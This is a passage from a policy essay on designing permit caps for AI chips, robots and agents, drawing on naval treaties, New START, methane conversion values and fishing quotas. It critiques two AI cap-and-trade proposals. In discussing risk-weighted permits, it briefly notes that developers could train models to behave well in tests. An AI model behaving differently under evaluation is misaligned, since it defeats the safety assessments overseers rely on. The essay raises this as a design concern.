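The treaty also limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but did not limit how many a country could build. By 1927 the British Empire was building thirteen cruisers of exactly that type, and Japan was building or planning eight. An American naval constructor called the design "an artificial type", because it gave up protection to fit speed and guns into 10,000 tons. The design of Nvidia's H20 chip likewise comes more from a regulation than from what customers wanted.

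### One warhead per bomber

New START, the 2010 nuclear arms treaty, used a much cruder counting convention. The *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspectors counted the actual warheads on a missile, but each heavy bomber counted as one warhead. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* gives a bomber's maximum load as 16 to 20.

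Neither side normally kept nuclear weapons on its bombers, so an inspector would have found nothing to count. American officials wanted to count the real weapons, according to Kristensen (2010), but Russia refused to let inspectors into the storage bunkers at its bomber bases. Kristensen worked out what the rule would have missed with the forces of 2010:

| Country | Actual deployed warheads | Warheads under the rule | Uncounted |
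|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,100 | 1,650 | 450 |
| Russia | 2,600 | 1,740 | 860 |

This is a terrible measurement, but the rule gave both governments a limit they could verify, and both announced in 2018 that they had met it. (Russia suspended the treaty in 2023, and it expired in February 2026.) The error was bounded, and therefore tolerable, because a bomber can carry only so many weapons, takes years to build, and also counted towards the limit of 700.

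The same approach would work less well for AI agents. A drafter could count each chip as a fixed number of agents, but a chip has no maximum load like a bomber's. The number of agents it can run rises whenever somebody releases a model that needs less computation to run.

### Methane in tonnes of carbon dioxide

Climate agreements add up different gases by converting them into carbon dioxide. A country multiplies the weight of each gas by its global warming potential, which is the heat a tonne of the gas traps over a chosen period divided by the heat a tonne of carbon dioxide traps. Methane traps a lot of heat but lasts only about 12 years in the air, so its value falls as the period gets longer. Gillenwater (2010), in *What is a Global Warming Potential?*, which he has updated since, lists the values from successive reports by the IPCC, the United Nations' panel of climate scientists:

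| IPCC report | Over 20 years | Over 100 years | Over 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 56 | 21 | 6.5 |
| 2013 | 84 | 28 | Not published |
| 2021 | 81.2 | 27.9 | 7.95 |

Scientists can improve each of these numbers, but they can't determine whether 20 years or 100 is the right period, because that depends on which harm people most want to avoid. Governments settled on 100 years. IPCC slides compare a permanent cut in methane with the permanent cut in carbon dioxide that counts as equal over that period. The two have similar effects after a century, but the carbon dioxide cut lowers peak warming less.

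Revising the values can make a country miss a target it had met. Suppose a country emits 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and 1 million tonnes of methane, which count as 121 million tonnes at methane's 1996 value of 21. It promises a 10% cut and emits 12.1 million tonnes less carbon dioxide. At the newer value of 28, its starting point was 128 million tonnes, so the same cut is 9.5% and the country has missed its target. Gillenwater explains that the Kyoto Protocol froze the 1996 values for this reason.

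Governments have since changed the values occasionally and with plenty of notice. In 2022, the parties to the UNFCCC, the United Nations' climate convention, required themselves to report with the 2013 values by the end of 2024 and to consider another update by 2028. *Cost-effective implementation of the Paris Agreement*, a preprint, argues for more flexibility because the conversion that makes climate policy cheapest changes over time. That may be right about costs, but companies would find it hard to plan around permits whose value kept changing.

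### Fishing boats

In 1969 Canada began limiting the number of salmon boats in British Columbia. Owners replaced small boats with larger ones that could catch more. When the government restricted the tonnage of replacement boats, and later their length, owners invested in better engines, electronics and nets. Economists call this capital stuffing. If a fleet stays at 1,000 boats but each boat gains 3% a year in catching power, after 20 years the fleet can catch about as much as 1,800 of the original boats.

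The boat limit, unlike the bomber rule, failed because owners could keep increasing what each boat could do. A simple count of robots would have the same weakness, and software would probably improve robots faster than engines and sonar improved boats.

Many fisheries now limit the catch instead. Inspectors can weigh fish at the dock, so a better boat doesn't let its owner land more. Crews sometimes throw small fish overboard to save their quota for bigger ones, so the weight landed is less than the weight caught. The closest equivalents for AI are completed tasks and hours of human work replaced, but inspectors can't measure either as directly as they can weigh fish.

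### What one permit covers

A drafter's most important choice is what a permit entitles its holder to have. A company might own 100,000 H100s, with permits for all of them, and want to replace them with the same number of B200s. By TPP, a B200 counts as about 2.28 H100s.

| | Cap on chips | Cap on H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Permits for 100,000 H100s | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Permits for 100,000 B200s | 100,000 | 228,000 |
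| B200s the company can run on its old permits | 100,000 | 44,000 |
| Capacity on its old permits, in H100-equivalents | 228,000 | 100,000 |

Under the cap on chips, the company more than doubles its capacity without buying a permit. If every company does this, the country's capacity more than doubles too. The cap would also speed up the switch to B200s, because a $30,000 permit adds $30,000 to the price of each H100-equivalent for the owner of an H100 but only $13,000 for the owner of a B200. Owners would scrap working H100s or send them to countries without a cap.

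Under the cap on H100-equivalents, the company has to buy 128,000 more permits or limit itself to 44,000 B200s, which provide the same capacity with fewer machines and probably less electricity. The conversion rule still causes some error. If the company serves customers with 4-bit numbers, which the H100 can't process quickly, those 44,000 chips do the work of about 200,000 H100s running at 8 bits. So this company's real capacity can still double under the better unit, though that isn't true for a company that trains with 16-bit numbers.

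The swap also needs a rule, because the company will want to test the new chips before it removes the old ones. The Washington Treaty gave a navy six months after completing a new battleship to make the old one unfit for war, and eighteen months to scrap it. Chips are much quicker to remove than gun turrets, so a few weeks of overlap should be enough.

A permit can be for a fixed amount or for a share of the total. New Zealand issued fishing quotas in 1986 as fixed numbers of tonnes, so the government had to buy quota back whenever it wanted to lower the catch. In 1990 it changed the quotas to shares of a total that it could set each year. Shares suit AI better for the same reason. If a government lowers a cap from 20 million H100-equivalents to 18 million, a company's 5% share falls from 1 million to 900,000, and the government doesn't have to cancel permits or compensate the company. The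 company bears the risk of a lower cap, so it will pay less for a permit.

### Who gets the first permits

Regulators can give permits to existing owners, sell them, or tie them to output. Under the first method, called grandfathering, a company's allowance is its past use multiplied by a factor below one. At a factor of 0.9, an owner of 5 million H100-equivalents would get permits for 4.5 million. A start-up with no chips would get no permits and would have to buy them from its competitors.

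Grandfathering also gives companies a reason to stock up before the rule begins. A drafter can prevent this by basing permits on holdings at a past date. The Washington Treaty did this when it gave special treatment to aircraft carriers that existed or were under construction on 12 November 1921, the day the conference opened. But the world's stock of AI chips tripled during 2025, so a base date one year in the past could leave a typical owner with permits for only a third of its chips. Holdings on the past date should therefore determine each owner's share of the permits, and the government should set the total separately.

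Auctions, which Plan A would use, avoid rewarding whoever bought the most chips in the past, and they raise money for inspectors. But they favour companies with a lot of cash. Five companies already hold 71% of the world's capacity, and a rich developer could buy permits it didn't need to keep them from a rival. A limit on each company's share of the total would help, and so would a rule that unused permits return to the government.

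A government can issue too many permits however it distributes them. European governments did this in the early years of the EU carbon market, and permit prices crashed. A cap on chips could also start too high if owners received free permits for however many chips they declared.

### Trading and saving

The arms treaties allowed no trade between countries. The Washington Treaty forbade its members to sell or give warships to a foreign navy, and New START banned transfers to third parties. The main purpose of these treaties was to maintain a balance between countries, which a market could have upset. The same is true of a chip cap between the United States and China, though companies could still trade within each country without affecting the balance.

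Trading permits makes errors in the conversion rule more harmful. If the rule counts a chip at half of what it can do, the companies that benefit most from the undercounting can outbid everyone else for permits, so the permits move to where the undercounting is worst. Without trading, each company could exploit the error only up to its own allowance.

Letting developers save unused permits for calculations would be dangerous, though saving makes sense for carbon dioxide, which stays in the air so long that the year of emission hardly matters. A developer with a yearly allowance of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP could save for five years and then use 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP on one training run. Better methods would also make the saved calculations about 2.5 times as productive each year, at the rate Pistillo and colleagues cite. A regulator could cancel saved permits, or cut their value by 60% a year,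 which would roughly offset the gain.

Permits to hold chips are simpler, because a permit that goes unused this year doesn't need to carry over to the next. A company that owns fewer chips than its permits allow can sell the spare permits, lease them out for the year or leave them unused.

### When the unit changes

Revisions are easier to accept if the first agreement schedules them. The Washington Treaty called for a conference after eight years to consider technical developments. Eight years would be far too long for AI chips, since Nvidia's H20 went from first sale to a government ban in 14 months. A revision every two or three years, with a quick procedure for new kinds of chip, seems more suitable.

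Under New START, either side could raise what it believed was an emerging new kind of weapon in a joint commission, but the treaty did not say how the weapon would count in the meantime. A chip or robot permit law would need a default for new products, because makers will try to sell as many as they can before a ruling. The safest default is to count anything new under the strictest rule that could plausibly apply, which also gives the maker a reason to hand over test results quickly.

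If permits are shares of a total, revising the unit leaves each holder's share unchanged, but a holder may need more permits than before for the machines it already owns. Letting old machines keep their old scores forever is the easiest settlement to negotiate, and it caused the discrepancy in the British fleet. This exemption would matter less for chips, which last a few years, than for battleships, which the treaty's signatories expected to serve for twenty.

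The drafters in 1922 also had to decide how far navies could improve their existing ships. A navy could add up to 3,000 tons of protection against aircraft and submarines to an old battleship, but with a few exceptions it could not change the main guns or the side armour. This was easier to enforce than a limit on robots' software updates would be, because a foreign observer could see a ship's guns from the shore.

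### A cap-and-trade market for inference

Bornstein and Bedi propose a yearly market in permits for the computation that companies use to serve customers. They leave out training because they fear that a cap on it would harm research. Their aims are to cut emissions and to help small companies, which could sell permits they didn't need. The formula comes from carbon markets:

allowance = output × benchmark × assistance factor.

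Output is the number of calculations the company performs. The benchmark is the energy that a fairly efficient company would need for each calculation, and the assistance factor, normally 1, lets the regulator favour or penalise a company, for example for using clean or dirty electricity. (The paper gives the benchmark in watts per FLOP, but a yearly budget has to be in units of energy, such as joules or kilowatt-hours.)

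Suppose the benchmark is one joule per trillion calculations, and a company performs 10<sup>27</sup> calculations a year, roughly the paper's estimate for OpenAI. Its allowance is 10<sup>15</sup> joules, or 278 gigawatt-hours. If it needs only 0.8 joules per trillion calculations, it uses 222 gigawatt-hours and can sell permits for the other 56.

Suppose the company doubles its output the next year, and the regulator tightens the benchmark by 10%. The allowance rises to 500 gigawatt-hours. If every company grows like this, total allowances rise by 80%, so the scheme doesn't limit the total. Bornstein and Bedi say openly that they would leave output uncapped to avoid driving companies abroad, but most people would expect a cap-and-trade scheme to limit the total.

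The regulator could give it one with a small change, by using last year's output in the formula. A company that only matched the benchmark could then never grow without buying permits from one that shrank. A company that beat the benchmark could still grow. If it used 0.8 joules against a benchmark of 1, its allowance would cover 25% more calculations than the year before, and this growth would compound. The paper mentions the European Union's two-year rolling average as an example of how to measure output, so using past output would fit the proposal, although newcomers would have no allowance at first.

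The main proof concerns how much computation a company would choose to use. In the model, using *x* calculations leaves a loss of *x*<sup>−*k*</sup> from imperfect performance, which shrinks as *x* grows, and costs *a* per calculation. The company does best at

*x* = (*k* ÷ *a*)<sup>1 ÷ (*k* + 1)</sup>.

With permits that trade at a price *b* per calculation, the best amount becomes

*x* = (*k* ÷ (*a* + *b*))<sup>1 ÷ (*k* + 1)</sup>,

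which is always smaller. The reason is that every calculation the company performs uses up a permit it could have sold. With *k* = 1, *a* = 1 and *b* = 3, use falls from 1 to 0.5.

The algebra is correct, but the second formula doesn't include the size of the allowance. A company uses 0.5 calculations whether it has permits for 10 and sells 9.5, or has permits for 0.1 and buys 0.4. The reduction comes entirely from the price *b*, which is assumed rather than derived from supply and demand. If every company had permits for 10, nobody would want to buy, the price would fall to zero and use would go back to 1. A tax of *b* per calculation would produce the same result.

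The proof also assumes a fixed allowance, but the proposed formula ties the allowance to output. If it follows the current year's output, a company that beats the benchmark earns spare permits by calculating more. With the same numbers, a company that needs 0.8 joules where the benchmark is 1 receives permits for 1.25 calculations for each one it performs, and it can sell the extra 0.25 for 0.75. Its net cost per calculation drops from 1 to 0.25, and its best amount doubles from 1 to 2. The scheme would then subsidize efficient companies and tax inefficient ones. That would encourage efficient hardware, but it might well increase total computation.

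### Permits weighted by risk

In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, a 2026 opinion article on the World Economic Forum's website, Christoph proposes permits for training. A regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes and cap the total computation they could use in a given period. Developers would buy permits at auction and could trade them. The new element is a risk multiplier, based on independent evaluations, so that a developer with strong safeguards would need fewer permits for the same run.

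The article gives no numbers, so suppose the cap is 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP and the multiplier ranges from 0.5 for the safest developers to 2 for the least safe. The actual total computation could then be from 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. If the safest developers really create half as much risk per calculation, this variation is how the scheme should work, and it gives companies an incentive to invest in safety that no other permit described here provides. But if evaluators give every developer a multiplier of 0.5, the effective cap doubles.

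Christoph favours computation because it is a physical quantity that outsiders can verify, while judging a model's capabilities is subjective. His multiplier reintroduces that subjectivity. A company whose multiplier fell from 1 to 0.5 would halve its permit bill, so it would look for lenient evaluators and train its models to behave well in tests. The evaluators would also have to set the multiplier before the run, when there is no model to test. They could base it on the developer's record and security at first, then charge or refund the difference after testing the finished model.

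He cites banking, where regulators require more capital for riskier assets, as proof that such tensions are manageable, but the history is less encouraging. Before the financial crisis of 2008, American rules gave top-rated mortgage securities a risk weight of 20% and ordinary home loans 50%. Banks could therefore cut their capital requirement by holding much the same loans as securities, many of which then lost most of their value.

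Christoph admits that developers might split up their work to stay below the threshold for a high-stakes run. He would use random audits and rising penalties to make compliance cheaper than evasion. If permits for a run cost $100 million and an audit has a 10% chance of catching a developer without them, the fine has to exceed $1 billion. Large developers could pay that, but a start-up might go bankrupt first, so personal liability or an upfront deposit would work better for small companies.

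He also notes that emissions under the European scheme have fallen by about 47%, after regulators tightened a cap that was too loose at first. Other policies, such as subsidies for wind and solar power, contributed to the fall. Still, the European experience shows that a regulator can start with too many permits and correct that later, provided the unit is sound, since tightening a cap doesn't help if nobody can measure the emissions.

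### Prices or quantities

A government could also charge for each unit and let companies decide how much to use. Martin Weitzman's 1974 article *Prices vs. Quantities* is the standard analysis of this choice. His regulator doesn't know exactly what it will cost companies to cut back. If it sets a quantity, the amount is certain but the cost might turn out to be very high. If it sets a price, the cost of each further cut is certain but the amount is not. With straight-line curves, the advantage of a price over a quantity is

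σ<sup>2</sup> × (*c* − *b*) ÷ (2*c*<sup>2</sup>),

where σ<sup>2</sup> is the variance of the regulator's error about costs, *c* is how steeply the cost of each further cut rises, and *b* is how steeply the benefit of each further cut falls. A price is better when *c* is larger and a quantity is better when *b* is larger. In plain words, a government should fix the amount if a small excess could do great harm, and fix the price if being slightly over or under matters little.

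For AI, the choice between a cap and a charge depends on which harm the policy is meant to prevent. If AI research might run out of control beyond some level of computation, the harm rises sharply near that level and a cap makes sense. Job losses from robots probably grow more gradually, so a charge per robot would work about as well as a cap and would avoid the risk of a very high permit price.

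Weitzman assumed that the regulator could measure the quantity. When it can't, the choice between a charge and a cap changes somewhat. Suppose buyers spend $60 billion a year on chips and permits whatever the price. Chips cost $30,000 per H100-equivalent, and the government either charges another $30,000 per H100-equivalent or caps the total at 1 million. Both rules give 1 million H100-equivalents at first. The table shows what happens if new chips are scored at half their actual performance, or if the scores are right but spending doubles.

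| Situation | With a charge of $30,000 | With a cap of 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Correct scores | 1 million | 1 million |
| New chips score half of their real capacity | 1.33 million | 2 million |
| Correct scores, but spending doubles | 2 million | 1 million |

With wrong scores, the charge falls to $15,000 for each real H100-equivalent, but buyers still pay the full $30,000 for the chip itself, which limits how much more they buy. Under the cap, the permit price falls to zero and capacity doubles. A charge therefore works better than a cap when the unit is bad, at least on these assumptions, but a cap works better when demand booms. AI has both problems. Spending on chips has grown so fast that a fixed charge would soon restrict very little. This favours a cap for chips, where the unit is fairly good. A charge is more attractive for robots, where the unit is poor.

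A charge still requires some measurement, since somebody has to count what companies owe it on. A government can also combine a charge with a cap by promising to sell permits beyond the cap at a high fixed price. This protects companies from extreme costs, but the cap is no longer a firm maximum, which a rival country would be unlikely to accept in a treaty.

### Separate classes or one common unit

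When different things are too hard to convert into a common unit, drafters can put them in separate classes, each with its own cap. The naval powers tried both conversion and separate classes for cruisers. EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty* explains that the United States wanted a few heavily armed cruisers to accompany its battle fleet, while Britain wanted many lighter ones to police its empire. A unit that suited one country would have put the other at a disadvantage.

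In 1929 American negotiators suggested a "yardstick" that would convert every cruiser into equivalent tons according to its weight, age and guns. Admiral Hilary Jones, the US Navy's expert, valued a ship with 6-inch guns at 0.96 of one with 8-inch guns, because smaller guns fire faster. He thought a cruiser kept 60% of its value after 20 years, but the navy's General Board thought 50%. If the factors multiply, an old 7,000-ton cruiser with 6-inch guns was worth

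7,000 × 0.96 × 0.60 = 4,032 tons

to Jones, and 3,360 with the Board's figure for age. These were experts on the same side. They also kept their values secret from the British, so the two governments never had a common unit at all. Braisted reports that the Board considered the age and gun factors subjective and preferred plain tonnage by class.

The *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, which the powers signed in London in 1930, used classes:

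| Class | United States | British Commonwealth | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches | 180,000 tons | 146,800 | 108,400 |
| Cruisers with smaller guns | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 |

The treaty still needed one conversion. For each of its last three heavy cruisers that the United States gave up, at about 10,000 tons each, it could build 15,166 tons of light cruisers. The negotiators seem to have chosen this rate to equalize the American and British totals, not to measure fighting value. If the United States gave up all three, its cruisers would total 338,998 tons, almost exactly the British 339,000. The negotiators could agree on the rate because it applied to only three ships.

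Classes would suit robots for the same reason. Suppose a country allows 1 million humanoids and 4 million factory arms. Under a single cap of 5 million robots, companies could use every permit for humanoids, giving the country five times as many as it intended. Separate caps prevent this. The London treaty also let a navy move tonnage between light cruisers and destroyers, up to 10% of the class that received it. A similar rule would limit humanoids to 1.1 million, so even a very bad conversion rate could do only limited damage.

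Makers exploit classes by designing machines to fall just inside the more generous one. Japan built its four Mogami cruisers with fifteen 6.1-inch guns each so that they counted as light cruisers, then replaced them with ten 8-inch guns each after the treaties had lapsed. A robot maker could do the same with software, by selling a machine as a simple warehouse cart and later sending an update that lets it use its arms for anything. A class should therefore depend on the machine's body, such as whether it has arms and can move around, and not on the software it ships with.

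The London drafters sensibly exempted ships between 600 and 2,000 tons only if they had no torpedoes, no large guns, no more than four medium guns and a top speed of 20 knots or less. A robot law could similarly exempt machines that are light, slow and unable to grip anything. That would keep nearly all robot vacuum cleaners off the register without having to define them.

Every extra class adds a number to negotiate and makes the market for permits smaller, so drafters shouldn't use more than they need. A common unit is better where different measures give roughly the same answer. A B200 counts as 2.3 or 2.4 H100s by both TPP and memory bandwidth, so one unit works for both chips. The H20 is an exception that a second cap, on bandwidth, could handle. Separate classes are clearly better for robots, because a factory arm can count as anything from a fifth of a humanoid to ten humanoids, depending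 on the measure.

AI agents don't fit either approach well. An agent that does research and one that answers customers may be copies of the same model on the same chip, and an operator can switch between the two jobs in seconds. A government could still divide the hardware, for example by requiring developers to do research only in certain buildings and capping the chips there. Inspectors would again be counting chips, but they would also have to make sure that nobody used chips in other buildings for research.
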